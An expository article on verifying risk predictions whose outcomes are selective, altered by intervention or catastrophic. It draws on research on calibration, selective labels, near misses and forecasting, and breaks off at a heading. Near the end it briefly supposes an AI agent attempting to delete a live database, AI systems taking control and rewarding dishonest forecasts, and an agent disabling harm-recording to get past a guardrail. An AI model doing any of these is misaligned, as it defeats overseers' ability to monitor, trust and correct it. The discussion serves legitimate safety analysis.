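The tests used language models with about 8 billion parameters. The main models had been trained further to follow instructions, which tends to make models overconfident, and the reference models were the versions from before that training. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the ECE fell from 0.127 to 0.035 for Qwen3 and from 0.166 to 0.022 for Ministral 3. For Llama 3.1 it fell only from 0.253 to 0.134, while temperature scaling with true labels reduced it to 0.036. Accuracy barely changed for any of the three.

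The guarantee assumes that the reference is calibrated on the kind of cases the main model will be used on. If the reference is slightly miscalibrated, the guaranteed improvement shrinks and can disappear. Developers can check the reference's calibration on a small labelled sample. In the hazard example, a reference that correctly put the average risk at 2% would show that the system's 1.1% was too low. But a reference trained on the same later judgments would also put the risk at 1.1%, so the method would leave the error uncorrected.

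### Combining an audit with cheap judgments

The remedy that assumes least about the later judgments is to check a random sample of cases against the truth. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines such an audit sample with a much larger number of cheap judgments:

estimate = average judgment over the unaudited cases + average of (truth − judgment) over the audit sample.

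Suppose a system has made a million later judgments, of which 1.1% are flags, and its developers audit another 10,000 cases. They find 200 hazards, but the later judgment flagged only 110 of the audited cases. The average difference is 90/10,000, or 0.9 percentage points, so the estimated hazard rate is 1.1% + 0.9% = 2%. These figures leave out chance variation. The estimate would typically be off by 0.14 points using the audit alone, and by 0.10 points using the later judgments as well. Matching that precision with audits alone would take about 18,000 cases.

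The estimate is unbiased even if the later judgments are poor, but poor judgments make it less precise. In *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, van der Laan and van der Laan (2026) point out that precision can suffer even when the judgments rank cases well, if the probabilities are off. Suppose the later judgment gives 5% of the cases a 60% probability of being hazards and the rest 0%, but the true shares of hazards in the two groups are 20% and about 1%. With the same 10,000 audits, the combined estimate would typically be off by 0.16 percentage points, which is worse than using the audit alone.

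They propose first using the audit sample to recalibrate the judgments. In this example, 60% would become 20% and 0% would become about 1%, which would reduce the typical error to 0.13 points. They study two corrections: a straight line, which is more stable when the audit sample is small, and isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never decreases. They proved that in large samples, no other correction of that kind gives a more precise estimate than isotonic regression. Using the same audited cases to fit the correction and to estimate the average can introduce a small bias. The paper also gives a version that avoids this by correcting each case with a fit that excludes it.

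These methods assume that the developers choose the audit sample completely at random. If they audited only flagged cases, they would never find the hazards that the later judgment missed. The audit must also be accurate, but a person who labels the same dark video may miss the same pedestrians that the car missed.

An audit of the overall average also doesn't reveal where the errors are. In the day-and-night example, it would show that hazards are 2% of all cases, but the system could still put the risk at night near zero. To correct that, the developers would have to compare the audit results with the later judgments separately for day and night, with enough audited cases in each group.

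## When only some predictions resolve, or acting on them changes the outcome

A random audit works only if someone can still find out whether each sampled prediction was right. That can be impossible when a self-driving car permanently loses sight of a shape behind a van, or when it brakes to avoid a predicted collision and nobody can tell whether the collision would have happened. Waiting longer doesn't help in either case, and the predictions that can be scored may not be representative of the rest.

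### Outcomes that depend on an earlier decision

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail decisions as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases them. Judges also notice things that aren't in the file, such as how a defendant behaves in court. A model that looks well calibrated on released defendants may therefore be badly wrong about those in jail, even if their files look the same.

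Medical researchers have studied a version of this problem for much longer and call it verification bias. Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. Cronin and Vickers illustrate the bias with a hospital that scans 500 people for a disease and uses biopsies to find out who has it (*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, 2008).

| Scan result | People | Biopsies | Cases found | Estimated cases in the whole group |
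|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But most people with normal scans never had a biopsy. The correction assumes that, among people with the same scan result, the disease is equally common with and without a biopsy. By the corrected count in the last column, the scan detected only 67 of 117 cases, or 57%. The assumption fails if, for example, people with symptoms are more likely to ask for a biopsy.

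The corrected figure can also depend on one or two people. It would be 77% if the biopsies had found two cases among people with normal scans, and 87% if they had found one. Cronin and Vickers simulated studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test. The true AUC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of the corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. A study of 100 people would be about as precise if all of them had the test. A car's developers face the same problem if they mainly check the shapes that the car flagged.

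### A robot that avoids what it rates as dangerous

A robot that learns from its own driving sees only the outcomes of the routes it takes. If it estimates that it will get stuck in tall grass, it drives around the grass, and the estimate never resolves. *W-RIZZ* (2024) notes that methods that learn this way may treat unfamiliar ground as impassable. They can also make the opposite mistake and treat impassable ground as passable. According to *SyNeT* (2026), most of these methods learn from ground the robot has crossed and from unlabelled ground, without confirmed examples of ground it can't cross. This makes them sensitive to biased data and rare obstacles.

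Avoidance makes the estimates too pessimistic on average. Suppose a robot encounters 100 kinds of ground and has a 10% chance of getting stuck each time it crosses any of them. It crosses each kind ten times, then avoids every kind on which it got stuck at least three times. By chance, it will avoid about seven kinds. Its estimates of their risk will permanently stay at 30% or more, because it never crosses them again. It will also estimate zero risk for the 35 or so kinds on which it never got stuck, but it keeps crossing those, so it can correct the mistake.

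This is known as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that the bias remains even if the learner tries the bad-looking option less often instead of avoiding it entirely. Too much caution is often acceptable in a robot, but a car that wrongly treats the road shoulder as impassable won't use it to get out of the way of a truck.

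One partial solution is to spread the labels further. *FLINT* (2026) tested this with a wheeled robot in forest and on gravel. Its best methods extended the "passable" label from the strip the robot had driven over to the rest of the same surface. This doesn't help with kinds of ground the robot has never crossed.

Developers can also compare decision-makers who differ in caution. Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method starts with the defendants whom a lenient judge released, because their outcomes are known. The researchers use the model to choose which of these defendants to detain until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. They then compare how many of the defendants still released failed to return to court with how many of those released by the stricter judge did. The comparison is fair if the court assigns cases to judges at random. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data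 from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) analyses when differences between decision-makers are enough to determine a model's true error rate.

A fleet of robots could do something similar. Some would cross ground with an estimated risk of up to 20% and others up to 40%, with routes assigned at random. The robots with the 40% limit would get stuck more often, and no robot would collect data on ground above 40%.

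### When the resolved cases are representative

Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, work out when a calibrated score stays calibrated on the cases that survive a selection. Let the error be the outcome, coded 0 or 1, minus the stated probability. Among cases with the same stated probability,

average error of survivors = average error of all cases + covariance of error and survival / share that survives.

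If the score is calibrated, the average error across all cases is zero at each stated probability. The score is then also calibrated on the cases whose outcomes are observed if and only if, at each stated probability, the error is uncorrelated with whether the outcome is observed.

Their numerical example also applies to the car. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 shapes a 10% chance of being a pedestrian, and 100 of them are. It gets a close view of only 200, and 40 of those are pedestrians, perhaps because people are walking towards a crossing on the car's route. The covariance is (40 − 0.1 × 200)/1,000 = 0.02, and dividing by 0.2, the share of shapes seen up close, gives an error of 0.10. The car's estimates were right for the full set, but checking them against only the close views would make 20% look correct. Among the 800 shapes it didn't see up close, the true share of pedestrians is 7.5%.

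Selection by score alone is harmless. If the car follows up every shape with a score above 5%, the resolved shapes with a score of 10% still represent all shapes with that score. Selection is also harmless if it uses only information that the model had and fully used. Selection causes a problem when it depends on something relevant that the score leaves out.

Even selection that doesn't bias a calibration check can leave large gaps in the data. A robot that avoids all ground with an estimated risk above 20% selects by its estimate alone, so it can check its lower estimates fairly but gets no data on the higher ones.

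Somani and colleagues measured the effect in a large advertising system where they had relevance labels even for ads that users never saw. The same model's ECE was below 2 percentage points at first but about 8 points among the ads that passed a later filter. Refitting the correction on those ads reduced the error by 60% to 71%. This is the right solution for an auction, which includes only those ads, but it would be wrong for the car, which has to act at 80 metres, before it knows which shapes it will see up close.

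Selection can even reverse a model's ranking of patients by risk. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram (ECG) whether a patient would need a stent or bypass surgery, which doctors can confirm only with an invasive test. The models had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77 among tested patients, but their AUCs for serious heart problems within 30 days among untested patients were 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing.

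The researchers explain that doctors usually test a patient with a normal-looking ECG only if something else worries them, such as severe symptoms. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with hidden disease, and a model may learn to treat it as a warning sign. The two sets of figures measure different outcomes, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the same kind of failure occurred in a simulation where the researchers knew the true probabilities.

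### Bounds on the risk in unseen cases

When developers don't know how the unseen cases differ from the observed ones, they can still calculate a range of possible values. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) does this for conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Missing outcomes are a particular problem for this measure because they may include a model's largest errors.

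The method limits how much the odds of the outcome can differ between seen and unseen cases that look alike. If p is the share among the seen cases and Γ is the limit, the share among the unseen cases lies between

p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp).

In the earlier example with 600 resolved forecasts out of 1,000, the overall miss rate could be anywhere from 6% to 46%. If the odds of a miss differ by at most a factor of two between resolved and unresolved forecasts, the miss rate among the unresolved ones is between 5.3% and 18.2%, and the overall rate is between 8.1% and 13.3%.

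More data of the same kind can't remove this uncertainty. When Mansouri increased the number of cases in a simulation from 1,000 to 100,000, the average width of the range fell from 0.61 to 0.15, but 0.09 of that 0.15 would have remained even with unlimited data.

The bounds require a yes-or-no outcome, a limit on the size of the loss, and some chance of observing every kind of case. Developers must also choose Γ from outside knowledge, because they can't estimate it from the data. In one test, Mansouri hid some known loan repayments in a way that corresponded to a Γ of 3. The estimated ranges never contained the true risk at any tested Γ below 2.

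A robot that never crosses ground above 20% doesn't meet the requirement that every kind of case has a chance of being seen. Mansouri's historical loan data didn't meet it either, because none of the 180,903 applicants with recorded credit scores below 660 had received a loan. The analysis had to extrapolate from other applicants.

Checking the most informative cases can narrow the range quickly. In another test, Mansouri revealed about 16% of the hidden repayments, choosing those that would reduce the ambiguity most. This removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, compared with 16% when cases were chosen at random.

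A risk estimate can only be checked against an outcome that actually happened. If a self-driving car brakes for a shape behind a van, a roadside camera may have recorded whether the shape was a pedestrian. But no record can show whether the car would have hit someone if it hadn't braked, or whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan.

### When braking prevents the collision

Suppose a car gives 1,000 warnings, each correctly estimating a 10% risk of collision if it doesn't brake. Without braking, there would be 100 collisions. The car brakes every time and prevents 90% of them, so ten occur. The estimates then look ten times too high compared with the outcomes. If developers retrain the car on these outcomes, it will learn to estimate the risk at 1%. If it brakes only when its estimate is above 5%, it will then stop braking, and the next 1,000 situations like these will lead to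 100 collisions.

Retraining on those collisions would bring the estimate back to 10%, and the cycle would start again. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) analyse this repeated updating in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. They assume that a higher stated risk leads to a stronger intervention and that each new model learns only from the latest data. They prove that the estimates can either settle at a value that accounts for its own effect on the outcome or end up alternating between two values. The estimates settle if the outcome responds weakly enough to changes in them.

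Settling isn't necessarily better. Suppose the car brakes harder when its estimate is higher, so that the share of collisions it prevents is nine times the stated risk. It then prevents 90% of collisions if it states 10%, but only 9% if it states 1%. If the current estimate is q, retraining gives a new estimate of

0.1 × (1 − 9q).

Starting from 10%, the estimates are 1%, 9.1%, 1.8%, 8.4% and so on, until they settle at 5.3%. The car then prevents 47% of the collisions, and 53 out of 1,000 situations end in a collision. Its estimates are perfectly calibrated, but there are five times as many collisions as when its estimate was 10%.

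Liley and colleagues compare the problem to flu vaccination. A high estimated risk leads to widespread vaccination, which makes flu less common. Someone who re-estimated the risk from that year's cases could then conclude that nobody needs the vaccine.

### Why useful warnings lose their calibration

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove a more general result about models that doctors use to decide whom to treat. A model calibrated on data from before its introduction stays calibrated afterwards only if, for every group of patients, the treatment stays the same or changing it doesn't affect the outcome. A model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction therefore hasn't usefully changed any decisions.

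The proof covers two groups of patients and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. With more groups, the model could in principle stay calibrated because benefits to some patients cancel out harm to others with the same score.

A loss of calibration doesn't prove that a model is useful, and a model that discriminates well between high-risk and low-risk patients can still do harm. In one of van Amsterdam and colleagues' examples, a hospital uses a survival model to choose which cancer patients receive radiotherapy. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital treats only those with slow-growing ones. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment die even sooner, and the model's discrimination improves.

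Useful warnings can have the opposite effect. If braking makes dangerous situations as safe as harmless ones, the AUC of the car's predictions falls. Developers who looked only at predictive performance might keep the harmful medical model and withdraw the useful warning system. An agent can also make a pessimistic estimate come true, for example by giving up early because it estimated a 20% chance of success.

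The theorem concerns a single prediction that doesn't specify the action. A car can correctly estimate a 10% risk if it holds its speed and a 1% risk if it brakes, but in each situation it can check only the estimate for the action it takes.

### Remedies and their costs

Developers can define the early prediction as the risk if the car doesn't brake. To check it, they can't just leave out the cases in which the car braked. If the car brakes whenever the predicted risk is above 5%, none of the 10% predictions will be left to check. If a human safety driver decides when to brake, the remaining cases will be those that looked safest to the driver. Suppose 100 of 1,000 situations would end in a collision without braking, and the driver brakes in 200 of the 1,000, including 60 of those 100. The other 800 lead to 40 collisions, so the risk without braking appears to be 5% when it is actually 10%.

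Developers could instead correct for the effect of braking. If braking prevents 90% of collisions, ten collisions imply that there would have been 100 without it. But if it prevents 80%, they imply 50, and if it prevents 95%, they imply 200. The estimated risk could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, depending on what share of collisions braking prevents, which developers can't learn from situations in which the car always braked. Even if they know that the share is exactly 90%, chance variation in the ten collisions would typically put the estimate off by 3 percentage points. With outcomes from 1,000 situations without braking, the typical error would be 1 point.

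The car can avoid part of this problem by scoring something that braking affects less. For example, it can predict where a pedestrian will be in two seconds and check the position whether or not it brakes. Dixit and colleagues' drone checked its forecasts of a frisbee's position this way. Unlike a frisbee, though, a pedestrian may react to the braking by stepping into the road. The car also needs a way to turn predicted positions into a collision risk, and checking the positions doesn't test that step.

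Randomizing gives more direct evidence. Liley and colleagues suggest a hold-out set, a random group of cases for which nobody calculates the score, so it can't affect what happens. However, these cases don't benefit from the score. If the car ignored a random 100 of its 1,000 warnings, there would be about nine more collisions, and the resulting risk estimate would still typically be off by 3 percentage points.

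Randomizing would be indefensible with pedestrians. It is easier to justify if little can go wrong, such as when a slow robot tries to push through tall grass. It can also be acceptable if both options are safe, such as braking now or half a second later with plenty of room to stop. But such experiments reveal little about the most dangerous situations.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that give a model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others. Such a trial shows whether using the model improves patients' outcomes, but not whether each stated risk is right. It also withholds the model from some patients who might have benefited.

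Developers can instead simulate what would have happened if the car had held its speed. This puts nobody at risk, but the result depends on assumptions about how the pedestrian would have reacted. The simulated outcome is another later judgment and can be biased like any other.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients treated after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors had withdrawn life support or another fatal complication had intervened. Three to five experts estimated each of these patients' chances of recovery with continued treatment. Training the researchers' model to match these estimates more closely generally made it less accurate for patients with known outcomes, and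 nobody can check whether it became more accurate for the others.

Developers can also report a range. If they know only that braking never causes a collision, ten collisions in 1,000 situations mean the average risk without braking was between 1% and 100%. If track tests show that braking prevents 80% to 95% of collisions, the range is 5% to 20%. The car can then act on the upper end, though this causes more false alarms.

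*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies how to retrain a model that influences people's behaviour when outcomes are known only for accepted cases. It shows that retraining on those cases alone can produce a model as far from the right one as the allowed settings permit. Adding a worst-case estimate for the rejected cases keeps the model within a limited distance of the right one. In a lending simulation, this worked almost as well as retraining on every outcome.

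The limit tightens as the system records more outcomes. But a car that acts on the upper end of its range brakes more often, so it collects less data on what happens when it doesn't brake.

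## When the harmful outcome almost never occurs

Even if a car could observe every outcome, its estimates of the worst harms would be hard to check because those harms are so rare. A fleet may drive for months without a fatal crash even if its true risk is ten times too high.

### How long a clean record must be

If a harm has a probability of p in each hour of operation, the chance of seeing none in n hours is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so after n hours without the harm, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in a million hours, developers need three million hours without the harm. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving around the clock would take 125 days to log that many, and a major software update during that time would make it doubtful that the earlier hours still applied.

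The problem is worse for deaths. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) notes that US roads had 1.26 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles in 2023. A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 238 million miles without a death to show, with the same confidence, that its death rate is no higher. Even a fleet with half that death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without one.

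Scoring rules don't solve this problem. Suppose the true risk of a collision is 0.001 and a car's estimate is 0.0001. The low estimate raises the expected Brier score from 0.0009990 to 0.0009998, a difference of less than one millionth. The log score is more sensitive, with the expected penalty rising from 0.0079 to 0.0093, but all of that increase comes from the rare collisions. In a log of 1,000 cases, there is a 37% chance that no collision occurs, in which case the low estimate scores better than the true risk under both rules. For the expected difference to be twice as large as its typical chance variation, developers would need about 20,000 cases with the Brier score and 11,000 with the log score.

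The Brier score also penalizes overstating a small risk much more than understating it by the same factor. When the risk is 0.001, stating 0.01 adds a hundred times as much to the expected penalty as stating 0.0001. Developers who use this score to choose between a system that overstates small risks tenfold and one that understates them tenfold will tend to pick the second.

Such an error can still greatly affect what the car does. If a collision is 5,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the car should brake at any risk above about 0.0002. If it estimates the risk at 0.0001 when the risk is actually 0.001, it holds its speed, and its expected loss is five times what it would have been if it had braked.

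### The forecaster's dilemma

If people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, the best strategy is always to predict one. For example, a car that estimates a 100% risk of collision in every situation would get a perfect score on the collisions. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) call this problem the *Forecaster's Dilemma*. Their examples include the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, though the scientists were later acquitted.

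They illustrate the dilemma with 10,000 simulated observations and three forecasts. The first is the best possible forecast given the available information, the second is always the long-run average, and the third, the "extremist", is always 2.5 higher than the first. The table shows their mean squared errors.

| Forecast | All observations | Largest 5% of observations |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
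| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist, whose forecasts are always too high, is by far the worst forecaster overall but scores best on the largest observations. Those observations are usually so large partly by luck, which puts them above even the best forecast, so the extremist's forecasts come closer to them.

Developers can avoid the problem by selecting cases based on the forecast instead of the outcome. For example, they could check all the situations in which the car estimated a risk above 1%, including the many that ended well. For forecasts of a quantity, such as the speed of an impact, some proper scoring rules give extra weight to the extremes. They can score the stated probability of exceeding each of many speeds and count the high speeds more. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers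 a similar remedy for single-number forecasts. However, weighting doesn't increase the number of disasters in the data. Lerch and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to think that the ordinary log score is better than the weighted scores for testing which of two forecasts is more accurate.

### From near misses to crashes

Near misses are far more common than crashes, so traffic researchers use them to estimate how often crashes will happen. They mainly use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for extrapolating from the most extreme events on record to even more extreme ones.

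Anis, Li and colleagues (2024) did this with data from Waymo's self-driving cars in *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*. At six sites in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, they measured each pair of vehicles' time to collision, which is how long the two would take to hit each other if both kept the same steering angle and acceleration. Ten times a second, software draws a circle around each vehicle, projects both paths forward and calculates when the circles would touch. They kept only the shortest time from each 20-second block of data on a pair.

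They then put a minus sign in front of these times, so that higher values are more dangerous and a crash is zero. In theory, the highest values from long blocks of data tend to follow a particular family of curves, the generalized extreme value distribution, almost regardless of how the individual values are distributed. The probability that a block's highest value is at most x is

F(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}.

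Here μ is the location of the curve, σ is its spread, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out. Once the researchers have fitted these three numbers to the near misses, they can read off the probability of a crash as the chance that the highest value reaches zero:

1 − F(0) = 1 − exp{−[1 − ξμ/σ]^(−1/ξ)}.

Adding this up over all the blocks gives the expected number of crashes, which they can scale up to a year.

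The result depends heavily on ξ, the shape of the tail. Suppose μ is −4 seconds and σ is 0.4 seconds. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes 1 − exp(−e^(μ/σ)), and the probability of a crash is 1 in 22,000 per block. If ξ is 0.05, it is 1 in 3,300, and if ξ is −0.05, it is 1 in a million. If ξ is −0.1, the fitted curve ends at zero seconds, so the probability is zero. With 200 independent blocks, an estimate of ξ would typically be off by about 0.05, so the same near misses could support any of these answers.

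Anis and colleagues made their estimates more stable by fitting all six sites together, so that sites with little data could draw on the others. They also let the curve depend on the vehicles' speed and how hard they were accelerating or braking. Their preferred model did 6% to 11% better than the alternatives on a measure that balances fit against complexity. But this measure tests how well the model describes near misses, so it can't show whether the crash probabilities are right. The study also left out pedestrians and cyclists.

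A follow-up, *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025), used another set of self-driving car data, from 28 sites along a road in Miami. It replaced the circles with rectangles the size of each vehicle and added near misses with kerbs and medians. The model's AUC was between 0.75 and 0.89, depending on the type of site and near miss. The study defines crash risk as the probability that the time to collision falls below a critical threshold, which is not quite the same as the probability of a crash. The AUC would also be the same if all the model's probabilities were ten times too low.

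### Whether near misses and crashes share causes

The evidence from real crashes is mixed. Anis and colleagues cite comparisons from 2014 and 2019 in which extreme value models predicted crashes better than traditional statistical models did. Li and colleagues, who include three of the five researchers behind the Waymo study, are more sceptical. They write that the correlation between near misses and crashes varies with the setting, the threshold and the study design. Many encounters with a time to collision under 1.5 seconds end safely. They conclude that measures like time to collision are reliable for ranking encounters by severity but not for estimating absolute risk, and that extreme value theory doesn't solve this because its assumptions about the tail are hard to verify.

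Serious crashes are also too rare for a thorough check. One large American study of everyday driving covered millions of miles and recorded only one or two thousand crashes, most of them minor.

Extrapolating from near misses to crashes makes sense if a crash is a more extreme version of a near miss, with the same causes. This is plausible for drivers who follow too closely, since braking slightly later can turn a near miss into a crash. Extrapolation makes less sense if crashes have different causes. An attentive driver with an aggressive style may have hundreds of near misses and never crash, while a driver who falls asleep may crash without having had a near miss all year. The Uber test vehicle in Tempe detected the woman on the road more than five seconds before it hit her but kept misclassifying her. Even a thousand near misses in which a car recognised a pedestrian and braked late would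 have revealed little about that failure.

The problem is worse if the car measures near misses with its own perception. A car that never detects a pedestrian will not record a near miss, however close it comes. Perception errors can also create false near misses. In *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, a review of 56 sources, Salah, Li and Wang (2026) note that a perception system can do well on standard tests and still produce vehicle paths too unstable for near-miss analysis, for instance because it confuses two vehicles. Extreme value methods are especially vulnerable to such errors because they keep only the worst value from each block, which may well be wrong. The review also found that no single near-miss measure is valid for every kind of encounter.

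Li and colleagues propose supplementing near misses with simulations of what could have happened, such as a driver reacting a little later. But they acknowledge that current simulators rarely produce the most dangerous combinations, such as late braking on a slippery road in poor visibility.

AI agents have near misses too. An agent might try to delete a live database and fail only because it lacks permission. Developers can count such attempts, but there is no obvious equivalent of the time to collision, which reaches zero when a crash occurs, so it is unclear what they would extrapolate.

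### Harms that end the record

Some harms would destroy the record of the forecast. Suppose developers check a drone's estimates of its crash risk using logs they download after it lands. If drones that crash are lost at sea, the logs will contain no crashes, however often drones crash. The developers can at least count the drones that didn't return, but nobody would be alive to make a similar count after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

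The 3/n rule doesn't apply to catastrophes that would leave nobody able to read the record, because it assumes that the harm would be in the record if it had happened. Any log that people can still read will contain no such catastrophe, whether the annual risk was 1% or 0.01%. A system trained on the resolved questions would get a perfect score by learning to state a risk of zero.

Comparing early predictions with later judgments fails in the same way. Suppose a system correctly estimates a 10% risk of such a catastrophe within a year. A year later, every surviving log shows its estimate falling from 10% to zero. The revisions should average zero, but that average has to include the cases where the estimate would have risen to 100%, and nobody is around to record those. A well-calibrated forecaster would therefore seem too pessimistic.

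A catastrophe can spoil the scoring without killing everyone. In the proposal for recursive forecasting, which scores each forecast against the model's next one, Arun considers what happens if AI systems take control from their developers. Those systems could then decide which forecasts to reward, so a forecaster that cares only about its reward would have no reason to predict the takeover honestly. If it expected the AI systems to reward the answer "no takeover", it would do best to give that answer whatever it believed, because the developers would also reward it if they stayed in control.

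Scoring the forecast just before a takeover doesn't solve this, because rewards given shortly afterwards could still influence the last forecaster in the chain. Arun therefore recommends the method mainly for events that developers confidently expect to resolve well before any takeover. Developers could ask for forecasts of early warning signs, such as the first failures of the measures that keep AI systems under control. Developers could score these forecasts, but turning them into a probability of takeover would require another estimate, which they couldn't score.

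### What forecasting research offers

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes using short-run questions as proxies to assess human forecasts that may never resolve. Ideally, each question correlates strongly with the long-run outcome but only weakly with the other questions. For example, someone who wanted to know whether AI will disrupt white-collar work by 2040 could ask about several signs that will be visible much sooner.

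The Forecasting Research Institute worked with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change these estimates the most.

The martingale property limits how useful such questions are for a sceptic. Someone whose estimate is 0.12% can assign at most a 1.2% chance to their estimate later reaching 10%. So any evidence that would raise their estimate must either be very unlikely, in their view, or raise it only a little. Even if everyone agrees on how to interpret a proxy, they may all be wrong about its connection to the catastrophe.

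Karger and colleagues also propose reciprocal scoring. Organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The teams can be scored within days, even on a question about the next 25 years. If each team expects the other to study the question carefully and give its best estimate, its own best strategy is to do the same. The teams could also score well in other ways, such as secretly agreeing on a number or both settling for the obvious guess, so the rules have to make these impractical.

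Scoring each team on how well it predicts the other's estimate only measures agreement, so if both teams put a risk at 1% when it is really 10%, both get excellent scores. It also gives the wrong incentive to a forecaster who has noticed something the others missed. If she believes the risk is 10% but expects the other team to say 1%, she will get a better score by predicting 1%. The danger is greater for AI systems, because two copies of a model could predict each other almost perfectly and share every mistake.

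Karger and colleagues call the method a silver standard and would trust it only as far as it proves useful, for instance by predicting outcomes that can be checked. They propose using it alongside ordinary scoring on questions that resolve, and report that the two kinds of score are highly correlated, at least in the short run. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the method works on questions where good forecasters might all be wrong.

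### Near-term accuracy and estimates of catastrophe

Another possibility is to trust the long-run estimates of people who are accurate in the short run. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tested whether this would favour high or low estimates. In it, 169 people made forecasts on 172 questions. Some were experts in fields such as AI and pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-run questions. Three years later, 38 of the questions had resolved.

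The results don't favour either side. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, reports that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various catastrophic risks were all close to zero and not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The experts did better on AI progress, though both groups underestimated it. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

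It may be too early to tell, since 38 questions are not many, but more questions like these might not help. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The same rule would always predict no catastrophe, and its record would be flawless until the first one happened. An AI system could have earned an excellent record on near-term questions in much the same way.

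### Limiting harm instead of calibrating it

If nobody can check an estimate of a catastrophic risk, a system could aim for an upper bound instead. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a way to calculate one in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* The system considers many theories of how the world works, each with its own probability that an action will cause harm, and updates the weight of each theory as data come in. The proposed guardrail takes the highest harm probability from any theory that is still plausible and blocks the action if that exceeds a limit. A standard Bayesian system would use the weighted average of the theories' harm probabilities instead.

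A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all more likely theories. Suppose three theories have weights of 90%, 8% and 2%, and the probability of harm under them is 0.1%, 0.5% and 30%, respectively. The weighted average is 0.73%, so a system with a limit of 1% would go ahead. With α = 0.05, the third theory is too unlikely to count, so the highest remaining probability is 0.5% and the guardrail also allows the action. With α = 0.01, the third theory counts, so the highest probability is 30% and the guardrail blocks the action.

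The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the guardrail's bound, provided that

α < δ × the starting weight of the true theory.

This works because evidence rarely counts heavily against the true theory. If the true theory starts with a weight of w, the chance that its weight ever falls below δw is at most δ. But α may have to be very small. If the true theory starts with a weight of one in a million and the developers want 95% confidence, α must be below 0.00000005, and almost any far-fetched theory could then block an action.

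This trade-off appeared in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times, and the game ended in an explosion if the reward exceeded a certain level. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. It rejected few actions when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent. It still overestimated the risk of most actions at that setting, but it usually underestimated the risk of those with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. A limit on each action can also be too weak for a whole game. Even if the agent knew the true risks, a 10% chance of an explosion at each of 25 steps would mean a 93% chance of an explosion during the game.

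The guarantee assumes that the true theory is among those the system considers, that the system can calculate each theory's weight, and that it gets reliable information about harm. If the true theory is missing, the remaining theories may all fail to predict the harm. Calculating the weights exactly is impractical for a realistic set of theories, and an agent might learn to exploit errors in an approximation.

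One theory may predict when harm occurs and another when harm is recorded. Their predictions are the same while the recording works, so no amount of data from that period can favour the correct theory, the one about actual harm. If an agent then disables the recording, the evidence will favour the theory about recorded harm. Bengio and colleagues propose keeping both theories on the plausible list. The guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper with the recording, provided the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

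Researchers can test such a guardrail where they know the true risks, as in the game, or on harms that are common enough to count. If its upper bound on the risk is 0.1% for each of 10,000 actions and 30 of them cause harm, at least one assumption is probably wrong. Even if none of them cause harm, that is no evidence that the bounds hold for a catastrophe unlike anything in the data.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

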